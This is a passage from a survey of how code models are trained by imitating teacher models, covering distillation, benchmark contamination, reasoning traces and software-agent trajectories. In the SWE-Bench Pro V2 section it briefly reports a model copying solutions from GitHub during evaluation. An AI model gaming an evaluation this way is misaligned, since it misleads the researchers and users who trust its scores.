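Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, used text from a teacher model from the start of training instead of fine-tuning an existing model. Their model, phi-1, which had only 1.3 billion parameters, first trained on about six billion tokens of real code and discussion, selected by a classifier for educational value, and under a billion tokens of Python textbooks written by GPT-3.5. It then solved 29% of HumanEval. Fine-tuning it on about 880,000 short exercises, also written by GPT-3.5, raised its score to 50.6%.

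Most of the improvement came from the exercises. In a 350-million-parameter version of the model, selecting the real code raised the score from 12.2% to 17.7%, adding the textbooks raised it to 20.1%, and adding the exercises raised it to 45%. Each exercise gave the student a function to complete from a written description, the same format as HumanEval.

After fine-tuning, phi-1 also became better at things the exercises did not cover, such as writing small programs with Pygame, a library for games, and Tkinter, a library for windowed interfaces. Format alone therefore doesn't explain the gain. Gunasekar and colleagues suggest that the exercises helped the model reorganise what it had learned in pretraining. They support this with selected examples rather than a measured success rate.

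Later students surpassed ChatGPT by wider margins. In *Smaller but Better* (2025), Chen and colleagues report that a 6.7-billion-parameter student averaged 66.4% across seven programming languages, compared with ChatGPT's 61.3%. But ChatGPT was no longer the teacher, and the paper's examples of faulty solutions from its training data came from Llama3-70B, an open-weight model.

### Why code imitation worked better than chat imitation

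In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues trained student models on ChatGPT's conversations and found no improvement on HumanEval. WizardCoder and Magicoder, which appeared the same year and were also trained on ChatGPT's outputs, did improve. Since the training data came from ChatGPT in both cases, the difference must lie in the student models or in the data itself.

One difference is the base model. Gudibande and colleagues used GPT-2 and LLaMA, which had learned mostly from ordinary text, whereas StarCoder had trained on about a trillion tokens of mainly code. The largest LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters, solved 23.7% of HumanEval, while StarCoder, at less than a quarter of the size, solved 33.6%. CodeLlama was LLaMA's successor with another 500 billion tokens of training on code. A student model that already knows a language's syntax and common algorithms can learn from an example how to apply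 them, without also having to learn them from that example.

The training data also differed. All 78,000 of Luo and colleagues' examples were about programming. By Gudibande and colleagues' estimate, only about 8,000 of their 50,000 ShareGPT conversations concerned code, and these were not chosen to cover programming systematically.

Training on programming data did not guarantee a large improvement. Code Alpaca raised LLaMA's HumanEval score by less than six points in Wang and colleagues' test, which allowed ten attempts per problem. When Luo and colleagues trained StarCoder on the same dataset, its score rose by about twelve points with a single attempt. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest that the base model matters at least as much as the subject of the data. No experiment here fully separates the two causes, which would require training StarCoder on the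 ShareGPT conversations and LLaMA on the WizardCoder data.

The two lines of research agree more than they appear to. Training on targeted data closed 64% of the gap on short factual questions for Gudibande and colleagues' larger LLaMA, which is similar to the HumanEval+ results above. WizardCoder and Magicoder are similar cases, since their makers chose one domain and a kind of task close to the test. Their results support the view that imitation works best when the base model is competent and the data is focused, but they don't show that a student can copy everything ChatGPT does.

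The evidence that imitation works also differs between conversation and programming. Vicuna did much better in public votes, which a confident style can influence, than on MMLU. Style can't raise WizardCoder's score on a test suite, but that score can still be inflated if the training data contains the test problems.

### Reworded test problems

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for strings of words from the benchmark. This search misses problems that a person or model has reworded. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reworded all the HumanEval problems, changing names, coding style and implementation until a standard search found no overlap, and trained CodeLlama on the result. The 13-billion-parameter version's HumanEval score rose from 36.0% to 81.1%, above the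 67.0% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. Even when trained on solutions translated into C, it scored 48.2% in Python.

Yang and colleagues then searched real datasets. For each test problem, they retrieved the most similar training example and used GPT-4 to check whether the two were the same problem worded differently. They found matches for 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems in Code Alpaca and for 13 in a public Evol-Instruct dataset. One HumanEval problem asks for a function that adds the numbers from 1 to *n*, and Code Alpaca contains a request for code that sums all numbers between 1 and *n*.

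Imitation data can contain benchmark problems even if nobody copied them. Adding the numbers from 1 to *n* is a standard beginner's exercise, and a model that writes 20,000 short tasks will probably include it. Human-written code has the same problem. Yang and colleagues found matches for 26 benchmark problems in a sample of StarCoder's pretraining data, so a base model may have seen some of the test before any imitation training.

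These matches are too few to explain the largest gains. If StarCoder had failed all 13 problems that Yang and colleagues found in the Evol-Instruct dataset, and then learned to solve them all, its score would have risen by 7.9 points. Luo and colleagues reported a gain of 23.7 points, and they had removed close matches from their own data, which they did not release. The contamination that Yang and colleagues found in Code Alpaca could account for up to 12.8 points, about as much as StarCoder gained from that dataset, but only if the base model had failed all 21 matching problems, which include some of the easiest.

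Similarity to the test also doesn't explain which dataset worked best. Wei and colleagues measured how similar three datasets were to HumanEval, based on shared words. Code Alpaca was the most similar on average and their own dataset the least, but models trained on their dataset did much better than those trained on Code Alpaca.

A student can still benefit from seeing the same kinds of problem, and phi-1 gives the most detailed evidence of this. Gunasekar and colleagues searched for strings of words shared between phi-1's exercises and HumanEval, and found no real overlap. But when they compared the structure and meaning of the code, 71 HumanEval problems had a close match among the exercises. Phi-1 solved 81.7% of those and 26.9% of the other 93. The matched problems were easier in general, since StarCoder, with a helpful prompt, solved 57.7% of them and 29.0% of the rest. But phi-1 did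 better than StarCoder only on the problems that resembled its exercises.

When Gunasekar and colleagues removed the closest matches and retrained phi-1, it again scored 50.6% overall, so it hadn't simply memorised those exercises. After they removed about 40% of the exercises, including many only vaguely similar to the test, it scored 45.1%, still above StarCoder's 41.5%. They treat this as proof that contamination did not cause the improvement. It does make memorisation an unlikely explanation, but on the 48 problems with no match even by the loosest standard, this version of phi-1 solved 13 and StarCoder solved 15.

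Gunasekar and colleagues also had a separate team write 50 unusual problems and used GPT-4 to grade the solutions. Phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%. The researchers describe phi-1's score as significantly higher, but it led by only one point, compared with ten or more on HumanEval. GPT-4 graded the code by reading it, which is less reliable than running tests. Together, the two results suggest that GPT-3.5's exercises made phi-1 very good at typical short functions but left it no better than StarCoder at unusual ones.

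### Testing students on new problems

A more general way to avoid contamination is to use problems that did not exist when the model was trained. In *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected 511 problems from programming contests held between May 2023 and May 2024, with an average of about 17 tests per problem. They recorded the date of each problem, so a developer can test a model only on problems published after its training data ends.

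Contamination can come from pretraining as well as from a teacher. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the problems that the contest site LeetCode published in May 2023 but almost none of those from September, the month the model came out, probably because its pretraining data included the earlier problems. Anyone who fine-tunes such a model, as Wei and colleagues did with a smaller one from the same family, starts from a base that may already contain some of the answers.

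Jain and colleagues therefore compared models only on problems from September 2023 onwards. They compared each model's score on the easy ones with its score on HumanEval+. The two scores were similar for base models and proprietary models, but many fine-tuned open-weight models scored far lower on the new problems. The most extreme example was DeepSeek's smallest fine-tuned model, which solved 59.8% of HumanEval+ but only 26.3% of the easy contest problems. A version of Magicoder beat Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet on HumanEval+ but did considerably worse than both on the contest problems.

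Greater difficulty can't be the whole reason, because it would have lowered the other models' scores too. Jain and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data for open models lacked variety, so the models learned to solve problems like those in HumanEval and generalised poorly. This fits the evidence from phi-1 and the weak results on MBPP+ and DS-1000. But some of the fine-tuned models, including DeepSeek's, came from companies that had not disclosed the sources of their training data, so this isn't a finding about imitation alone.

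Fine-tuning did improve performance on the new problems. Phind-34B, which Jain and colleagues list with WizardCoder and Magicoder among models trained on synthetic data, solved 21.0% of problems across all difficulty levels, compared with 11.5% for its CodeLlama base. GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest model in the comparison, solved about 40%, so Phind's fine-tuning closed roughly a third of the gap. That fraction is similar to what the other student models closed on MBPP+, and is probably a better guide to what fine-tuning achieved in those years than the near-parity on HumanEval.

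The gap was wider in tasks that involve understanding code than in writing it. GPT-4 Turbo scored 69% higher than DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter fine-tuned model at writing programs, 96% higher at working out the correct output from a problem description, and 134% higher at predicting what a given program would return. A developer who tests a student model only on writing functions would miss this weakness.

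### How much the teacher contributed

The best controls for the teacher's contribution are models trained without a proprietary teacher. One is OctoCoder (2023), a version of StarCoder that researchers trained on programmers' changes to real code, the programmers' descriptions of those changes, and conversations written by volunteers. The table compares OctoCoder with other attempts to improve StarCoder, although the evaluation settings differed slightly.

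| What researchers did with StarCoder | HumanEval |
|---|---|
| Used it as released | 33.6 |
| Changed only the prompt | 40.8 |
| Trained it on Code Alpaca | 45.7 |
| Trained it on human-written data (OctoCoder) | 46.2 |
| Trained it on the WizardCoder data | 57.3 |

A better prompt, without any training, produced a gain 30% as large as WizardCoder's, and training on human-written data produced one 53% as large. Code Alpaca's model-written answers were no better than OctoCoder's human-written data. WizardCoder did gain about 11 points more than OctoCoder, but that difference may not reflect GPT-3.5's greater ability, because WizardCoder's training tasks also resembled HumanEval problems more closely than a typical code change does.

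Wei and colleagues tested how much the teacher's ability matters by replacing ChatGPT with Mixtral, an open-weight model that scored 39.6% on HumanEval+, 26 points below ChatGPT. Training on 20,000 examples written by Mixtral raised the student's HumanEval+ score from 34.1% to 55.5%, far above Mixtral's own score and equal to that of the student trained on 75,000 ChatGPT examples. On MBPP+, the student trained on Mixtral's examples scored 50.4%, and the one trained on ChatGPT's scored 52.6%.

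Mixtral could hardly have passed on an ability it did not have. Wei and colleagues conclude that the training activated abilities the base model had learned from code in pretraining, and that the snippets of real code helped the teacher write better solutions than it would have alone. In another of their experiments, training on 32,000 examples without any Python still raised the student's Python score from 34.1% to 44.5%, which supports the first explanation.

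The student still learned more from the teacher's outputs than from raw code. Wei and colleagues also trained it on 75,000 real functions paired with their original comments. Its score on HumanEval+ did not change, and its average in other languages fell from 29.6% to 24.1%. Real comments are often vague or out of date, whereas a teacher can state a complete problem and then solve it. For short functions, this clarity seems to have mattered more than how advanced the teacher was.

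A model can even take over much of the teacher's role. Luo and colleagues had the 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama rewrite and answer the tasks, and a student of the same size scored 70.1% on HumanEval, compared with 73.2% when GPT-3.5 did the work. OpenAI's models still had some influence on the experiment. The tasks began as Code Alpaca, and the researchers had first fine-tuned CodeLlama on that dataset because its own answers were poor.

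StarCoder2-Instruct (2024) was trained without a proprietary teacher. Its base model wrote the exercises, solutions and tests, and the developers trained that model on the solutions that passed. The resulting model scored well above the base model on HumanEval. For short functions, a developer with a good base model and a way to run code could get much of the benefit of imitation without querying anyone else's model.

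## Copying reasoning for hard programming problems

In 2023, student models trained to write code learned from finished programs. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first of a new kind of model that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model of this kind whose full traces anyone could read.

Suppose a program must count how many pairs among 200,000 numbers add up to a target. The finished program is a few lines that look up each number's partner in a table. The trace might also include the rejected idea of comparing every pair, which would take about 20 billion steps, the observation that each number needs one particular partner, and the discovery that repeated numbers break the first table version. A student trained only on the finished program gets none of this reasoning.

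Copying reasoning made the training examples much longer. *Lecture 7* of the online RLHF Book gives approximate figures of 190 tokens per prompt for Alpaca's data and 8,300 for the 2025 OpenThoughts data.

### DeepSeek's distilled models

DeepSeek used R1 to teach six smaller open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families. According to the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the training set had about 805,000 samples, including about 395,000 in mathematics and 211,000 in programming. The programming samples averaged 7,400 tokens. For reasoning prompts, DeepSeek sampled several responses and kept only the correct ones. It trained the smaller models with supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning.

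| Model | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 16.9 | 954 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 37.6 | 1,189 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 39.6 | 1,205 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 53.1 | 1,481 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 57.2 | 1,691 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 57.5 | 1,633 |
| R1 (teacher) | 65.9 | 2,029 |
| GPT-4o | 32.9 | 759 |

Codeforces is a programming contest site that rates competitors much as chess players are rated. The seven-billion-parameter student beat GPT-4o on both measures. DeepSeek was copying its own model rather than a rival's, so the result shows what the method can do when the developer has complete reasoning traces and can get as many as it wants.

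DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could reach the same level without a teacher. It trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems. That model scored 40.2 on LiveCodeBench, against 57.2 for the distilled model of the same size. DeepSeek concluded that distillation gives small models better results for less computation, though surpassing the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

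The first conclusion holds for that training run. Two months later, Alibaba released QwQ-32B, a model of the same size trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It scored 61.3 on a test where DeepSeek's distilled model scored 58.1. The comparison also leaves out the cost of training R1, which a developer can ignore only if someone else has already paid for it.

### OpenCodeReasoning

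Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues at NVIDIA ran that later test in *OpenCodeReasoning* (2025). They wanted to see how far fine-tuning on traces could go in programming alone. They collected 28,904 contest problems and had R1 solve each one many times in Python, which yielded 736,712 samples. They then trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on these samples.

On LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to February 2025, the best students scored 51.3 with 7 billion parameters, 59.4 with 14 billion and 61.8 with 32 billion, compared with 65.6 for R1. The largest student almost matched R1 on easy problems (98.2 against 98.5) and came close on medium ones (76.2 against 79.8), but was further behind on hard ones (31.5 against 37.4).

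The paper doesn't give the base models' scores, so the gap closed needs a stand-in. Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LCB*, list a score of 28.3 on problems from the same months for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a sibling of the base model with extra training on code. From that starting point, NVIDIA's student closed

$$\frac{61.8-28.3}{65.6-28.3} = 90\%$$

of the gap, and DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, at 58.1, closed 80%. The choice of stand-in matters little. If the true starting score were 20, NVIDIA's figure would be 92%.

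Reaching that level took a lot of data. Two earlier projects had trained Qwen2.5 models of the same size on fewer traces. The model trained on 17,000 samples scored 30.1, hardly better than the stand-in, and solved 2.4% of the hard problems. The model trained on 114,000 scored 54.1. The datasets differed in more than size, but when Ahmad and colleagues enlarged their own from 25,000 samples to 736,712, the score was still rising at the largest size. The largest gains came from adding new and difficult problems. A thousand examples may be enough to teach a model to reason at length, but not to make it good at programming contests.

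They also ran R1's programs to see which were correct. Of 445,618 samples that came with unit tests, 151,251 passed. They then trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter student and tested them on LiveCodeBench. The copy trained on the whole set scored 54.1, the copy trained on the samples that passed scored 47.0, and the copy trained on an equal number that failed scored 52.3. Training on incorrect programs therefore produced a higher score than training on the same number of correct ones.

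The reason is probably that R1 failed mostly on harder problems. The experiment therefore compares wrong answers to hard problems with right answers to easier ones, and doesn't show that a wrong answer is better than a right answer to the same problem. But it shows that filtering by tests can do more harm by removing hard problems than good by removing wrong answers. Ahmad and colleagues chose to keep the wrong answers.

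### Results from 2026

In September 2026, another NVIDIA team reported the best results so far for students trained on traces, in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues). The team collected 22,000 contest problems and had the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash write 1.2 million traces. The student was Nemotron-3-Nano, which uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. The team tested teacher and student in the same way on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the 2025 finals of the university contest ICPC, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of olympiad-level problems. The table gives percentage scores for a single attempt.

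| | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 21.7 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| After fine-tuning on traces | 46.7 | 47.3 | 70.7 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 48.5 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
| Teacher | 55.3 | 65.8 | 69.5 |
| Gap closed by fine-tuning alone | 74% | 62% | 102% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the traces. Reinforcement learning on the untrained student raised its IOI score only from 21.7 to 24.9, though that run lasted just 30 steps and is weak evidence of what a longer one could do. The "student before training" had already had NVIDIA's general reasoning training, so these gains don't come from learning the right answer format.

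A much larger student, the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Ultra, had less to learn. Its IOI score rose from 45.5 to 50.7 with traces from the same teacher. On LiveCodeBench Pro it was already ahead of the teacher, at 72.6, and still rose to 74.5. With traces from GLM-5.2, a stronger open-weight model that scored 66.0 on the IOI problems, Ultra reached 59.4 and closed about 68% of the gap. In this case the better model was also the better teacher, unlike in the comparisons by Guha and colleagues. (The gains are approximate, because Ultra's training started from an intermediate version of the model and not from the released one.)

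Smaller projects get results in the same range. *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on traces for 200,000 invented contest problems. The model's score on LiveCodeBench problems from early 2025 rose from 23.4 to 59.1, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 63.4. The model's two teachers, a later version of R1 and a large Qwen3 model, have leaderboard scores of 68.7 and 74.1 on problems from those months. By this rough comparison, fine-tuning closed 79% of the gap to R1 and 70% of the gap to Qwen3.

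### Newer problems

Contamination could inflate these scores too. Wu, Li and colleagues collected published scores for two releases of LiveCodeBench, one with problems up to February 2025 and one with problems from February to May. The score of OlympicCoder, a seven-billion-parameter student trained on 100,000 traces, fell from 40.9 on the earlier release to 19.3 on the later one. Scores for two other seven-billion-parameter students fell less, from 51.3 to 44.5 for NVIDIA's and from 60.3 to 53.5 for X-Coder before reinforcement learning.

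The last two falls are the same size, 6.8 points, although NVIDIA's student had trained on real contest problems and X-Coder only on invented ones. Memorised problems in the trace data therefore probably don't explain most of the drop. The newer problems may be harder, or the models' pretraining data may have included some of the older ones. Ivanova and colleagues found that the scores of ten leading open-weight models dropped once problems were newer than the models' training data. Even so, the students kept most of their gains on the newer problems.

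Ficek and colleagues ran the Ultra student trained on GLM-5.2's traces during the IOI of August 2026, under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. The problems were not yet public, so contamination can't explain its score. It scored 535.4 out of 600, above the best human contestant's 498.27 and the 361.12 needed for a gold medal. The run was unofficial, and nobody from the IOI supervised it.

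Imitation accounts for only part of the system's performance. The system also wrote hundreds of programs per problem on up to 760 processors, submitted the most promising and used the resulting scores to write better programs. Training on traces raised the smaller student's IOI 2025 score from 130 points to 280, reinforcement learning raised it to 291, and this kind of search raised it to 468.

### Other programming languages

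The gains from traces transferred much less well to other programming languages. Ivanova and colleagues gave models the same LiveCodeBench problems in 12 languages. The table compares OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, an NVIDIA model trained on the outputs of the later R1, with that R1 itself and with the same Qwen stand-in for its base model.

| | Python | C++ | Java | Go | Rust | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
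| Stand-in for the base | 27.5 | 26.9 | 30.5 | 23.9 | 24.7 | 25.0 |
| Student | 64.4 | 44.2 | 40.8 | 11.5 | 2.8 | 22.7 |
| Teacher | 66.3 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 55.0 | 63.1 | 63.1 |
| Gap closed | 95% | 42% | 28% | −40% | −57% | −6% |

This student almost matched R1 in Python, but across all 12 languages it did slightly worse than a model trained on no traces. Testing it only in Python would therefore be misleading. The stand-in's extra training on code may exaggerate the losses, and some failures may be format errors, such as misreading the input. But if the student had learned to solve a problem first and then write the solution in the required language, its score shouldn't drop from 64.4 to 2.8 when the language changes.

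More varied data solves part of the problem. When Ahmad and colleagues added 356,000 C++ samples to their Python data, the 32-billion-parameter student's score on older IOI problems, which require C++, rose from 145.5 to 175.5, while its Python score hardly changed. A student trained on the C++ samples alone scored 60.6 on the Python benchmark, about a point below the student trained on twice as many Python samples. Reasoning learned in C++ evidently transferred to Python, perhaps because the base model already wrote Python well.

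### How far one example reaches

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured transfer in a small controlled experiment in *The Generalization Spectrum*. They trained copies of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on 64 contest problems, one by fine-tuning on reference traces and code and another by reinforcement learning. They took each copy at a point where it solved about 70% of the training problems and tested it on problems less and less like them. The scores are the percentages of problems solved in one attempt.

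| Test | Before training | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training problems, in Python | 26 | 69 | 71 |
| The same problems, in C++ | 24 | 44 | 63 |
| The same tasks with a new story | 29 | 29 | 43 |
| Other problems of the same type | 24 | 18 | 32 |
| Unrelated problems | 22 | 20 | 34 |

Fine-tuning helped with the same problem in another language, but not when the researchers changed the story around it. Reinforcement learning helped however much the new problem differed from the original. This fits the advantage of training on a student's own attempts, but 64 problems is a very small training set, and a model that goes over them until it knows most of them is likely to memorise them. NVIDIA's students trained on tens of thousands of problems and clearly improved on new ones. Imitation probably generalises because its data covers many different problems,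 while each trace teaches rather little beyond its own problem.

### Tasks outside competitions

Contest problems are short, self-contained and exactly specified, unlike most of a programmer's work, and skill at them can carry over poorly to other programming. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 scored 65.9 on the contest problems of LiveCodeBench, against 36.2 for DeepSeek's earlier model V3, but only 49.2 against 42.0 on the software repairs of SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek attributed the smaller gain to a shortage of software engineering problems in R1's reinforcement learning. Because R1 improved so little at software repair, a student model can't learn much of that improvement from R1's traces.

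Training on contest problems doesn't have to harm a model's other abilities. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) describes models trained on their own answers to contest problems, with no stronger teacher. One 30-billion-parameter model stayed within about two points of its earlier scores in mathematics, general programming, code understanding and general knowledge. Smaller models gained on some benchmarks and lost on others.

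### Open-weight teachers

In these experiments, all the traces with a known source came from open-weight models. OpenAI and other providers of proprietary models usually show customers only the answer and perhaps a short summary of the reasoning. Lambert thinks data without the reasoning itself would be very hard to train on. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) argues that hiding traces is not enough to prevent copying, because student models improved when they trained on traces that another model had reconstructed from answers and summaries.

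Proprietary models are still used for other tasks. Wu, Li and colleagues used OpenAI's models to invent X-Coder's problems and discard those that seemed unsolvable, but took the solutions from DeepSeek and Qwen. *Compete Then Collaborate* (2026) is an exception to the general shift and uses Claude, Codex, Gemini and Grok as teachers for a coding student. These teachers solved between 50% and 77% of 150 hard contest problems.

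The high percentages of the gap closed come from developers who had built the teacher or could download it, and who had every token of its reasoning. These percentages therefore don't measure how well anyone can copy a proprietary model. Someone copying one through its API wouldn't have the full reasoning and should expect to close less of the gap, unless they found a way to extract the traces.

The same results also make it harder to infer from a student's ability that it copied a proprietary model. A developer can now train an excellent contest programmer without sending a query to OpenAI or Anthropic. Lambert argues that this weakens the charge that open-weight models owe their strength to proprietary ones. The charge could still be true, because an open-weight teacher may have learned from a closed model, and its students would then inherit some of what it learned. *The distillation panic*,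 another essay in Interconnects, points out that such chains can be long. A developer might use a GPT model to make training data for a small tool that converts PDFs to text, then use the tool to produce data for a larger model. It would be very hard to say how much of the larger model's ability came from GPT.

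## Copying agents that work on software projects

Fixing a bug in a large project, unlike solving a programming contest problem, requires finding the right file among hundreds, and often requires running the code to discover what is wrong. AI agents do this work in a loop. The model writes a command, software called a scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model decides what to do next. To copy such an agent, a developer trains a student model on the teacher's trajectories, which are records of this loop.

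### SWE-bench Verified and its successors

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task consists of an issue, which is a bug report or request posted on the website GitHub, and the project's code from before the fix. In one issue, someone reported that Django, a framework for building websites, queries its database for a user even when it has no username to look up. The human fix was two lines that end the function early if the username or password is missing. An agent's solution must pass tests that failed before the fix and tests that already passed, and the agent doesn't see either set. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 after software engineers checked 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for unfair tests and vague descriptions.

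The strongest models have saturated SWE-bench Verified. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the top score had reached 97% by September 2026. OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. All the frontier models that OpenAI tested could also reproduce details of some problems or fixes from memory. A model that scores 97% fails only 15 of the 500 problems, so it must pass the tests for most of the roughly 82 flawed ones. A likely reason is that it remembers the original fixes.

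OpenAI at first recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks, leaving 642. They also blocked internet access, because one model had copied solutions from GitHub. The best of 11 systems solved 99.4% of the tasks in the repaired benchmark and the worst 87.2%, so it too is close to saturated. Scores still vary widely only on a subset of 51 hard tasks, from 52.9% to 98.0%.

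The open student models in this section score between 20% and 64% on SWE-bench Verified, so the benchmark can still distinguish them. But their base models may also have memorized some of the fixes, and training on trajectories could make the students better at using those memorized fixes.

### From an issue to a training example

Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026) is a large public dataset of trajectories. To see how the company made it, suppose one task in the dataset is an issue like the Django one, but from a different project.

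1. The teacher, the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B, receives the issue and an isolated copy of the project. It can run commands, edit files, write down thoughts and declare the task finished. Its instructions are to reproduce the problem before trying to fix it.
2. The teacher searches for the login function, opens the file and writes a short script that counts database queries. The script reports one query where there should be none.
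3. The teacher adds two lines to the function and runs the script again, which now reports zero. It runs the project's existing tests and declares the task finished.
4. The developer's software runs the task's tests on the result. If they all pass, the developer keeps the trajectory for training.
5. The student trains on the whole trajectory, but the loss counts only the tokens that the teacher wrote.

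The last step changes the usual fine-tuning loss slightly. If $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are all the tokens in the trajectory, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} m_t \log p_\theta(z_t \mid z_{<t}),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 for a token that the teacher wrote and 0 for one that came from the issue or a tool. The student therefore learns to write the search command and the two-line fix, but not to predict the script's output, which the computer will supply when the student is in use. Together AI's trajectories average about 41,000 tokens, and the teacher wrote about 190 tokens per step over roughly 50 steps, so less than a quarter of the tokens count.

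The company had the teacher attempt each task four or eight times. It kept 155,144 of the 258,134 trajectories, or 60%. On one group of tasks, the teacher solved 62.9% with one attempt and 80.3% with eight, so the extra attempts added harder tasks to the training set as well as more examples.

### The main experiments

For *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024), Pan, Wang and colleagues assembled 2,438 real issues from 11 projects. They spent about 200 hours preparing environments that could run old versions of the code, and had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet work on the issues.

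In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) avoided most of that labour by getting the current version of a project running and inserting bugs into it. They kept each bug that broke at least one test, and a language model then wrote an issue describing the problem. This produced 50,000 tasks from 128 projects and took about 20 hours of human work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 36% of its attempts at the tasks they gave it, and they used 5,016 of the successful trajectories.

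The table compares these projects with three from 2026. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) trained a student without using tests to select the data. The OpenThoughts-Agent dataset, by Raoof and colleagues, combines software issues with questions from computer users. All the students have 32 billion parameters, and the scores are percentages on SWE-bench Verified.

| Dataset | Teacher | Trajectories | Student | Before | After | Gap closed |
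|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 491 | Qwen2.5-Coder | 7.0 | 20.6 | 30% |
| SWE-smith | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5,016 | Qwen2.5-Coder | 6.8 | 40.2 | 65% |
| SERA | GLM-4.6 | about 25,000 | Qwen3 | 24.4 | 49.5 | 69% |
| OpenThoughts-Agent | GLM-4.7 | 100,000 | Qwen3 | 29.1 | 54.0 | at least 48% |
| CoderForge | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 155,144 | Qwen3 | 23.0 | 59.4 | at least 62% |

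The figure for SWE-Gym uses the 53.0% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the stronger of its two teachers, scored in the same scaffold. The last two figures are lower bounds. Both teachers were available by February 2026, when the best score by any model was 80.9%, so neither can have scored higher at the time.

Training on *CoderForge-Preview* (2026) raised the score by 36.4 points. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reported a larger gain of 42 points, from 22.0% to 64.0%, for an agent built on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. *SWE-Lego* (2026) brought the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 52.6% with only 18,000 trajectories.

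Differences of a few points between projects mean little, because the scaffold and the model's context limit also affect the score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% in one scaffold and 53.0% in another. The SERA student scored 49.5% with a context limit of 32,000 tokens and 54.2% with 64,000.

The main teacher models in 2024 and 2025 were proprietary, while most in 2026 were open-weight. *SWE-Next* (2026) is an exception, with 3,700 trajectories from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini. Shen and colleagues preferred open-weight teachers because proprietary APIs are expensive and often hide the full reasoning, which they consider essential to good data.

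Raoof and colleagues compared five teachers on the same kinds of task. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest on their benchmarks, but its students scored only 21.7% on a subset of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 28.0% for students of GLM-4.7 and 33.3% for students of Kimi K2.5. Hidden reasoning might explain this, but the experiment didn't test for it. The SWE-smith result shows that an outsider can copy much of a proprietary agent's ability to repair software, but a stronger proprietary agent doesn't necessarily produce a stronger copy.

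### What holds the students back

The SWE-smith student's main problem was getting stuck. Yang and colleagues found that 53% of its failures ended when it reached a limit on steps or cost, often before it had changed any code. In more than a quarter of its trajectories, it issued the same type of command at least ten times in a row, usually to look at different parts of a file. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in fewer than 4% of its trajectories. When the student repeated a type of command ten times in a row, it failed 89% of the time.

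When the student finished by itself, 60% of its solutions were correct, close to Claude's 63%. The tasks it finished were probably easier on average, so this doesn't show that the two were equally good at repairs. But it suggests that the student's biggest weakness was reaching a solution at all, which fits the theory of compounding errors.

Before fine-tuning, Pan and colleagues' student model repeated an identical action three times in a row on 29.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. Fine-tuning made such loops less frequent in nearly all their tests. Together AI's student also repeated text early in training. Penalising repetition raised its early scores but didn't help the best versions from later in training.

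Results also depend on which trajectories a developer chooses and how it constructs them. Raoof and colleagues trained students on two datasets of about 145 million tokens each. Training only on trajectories of at least five turns gave a score of 24.7% on the SWE-bench subset, compared with 19.3% for a random selection, so the advantage of longer trajectories doesn't come simply from having more text. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) compared different ways of constructing trajectories with the same teacher, and its own method raised the score by up to 10.8 points. Leaving the teacher's failed commands out of the loss, as SWE-Lego does, hardly helped.

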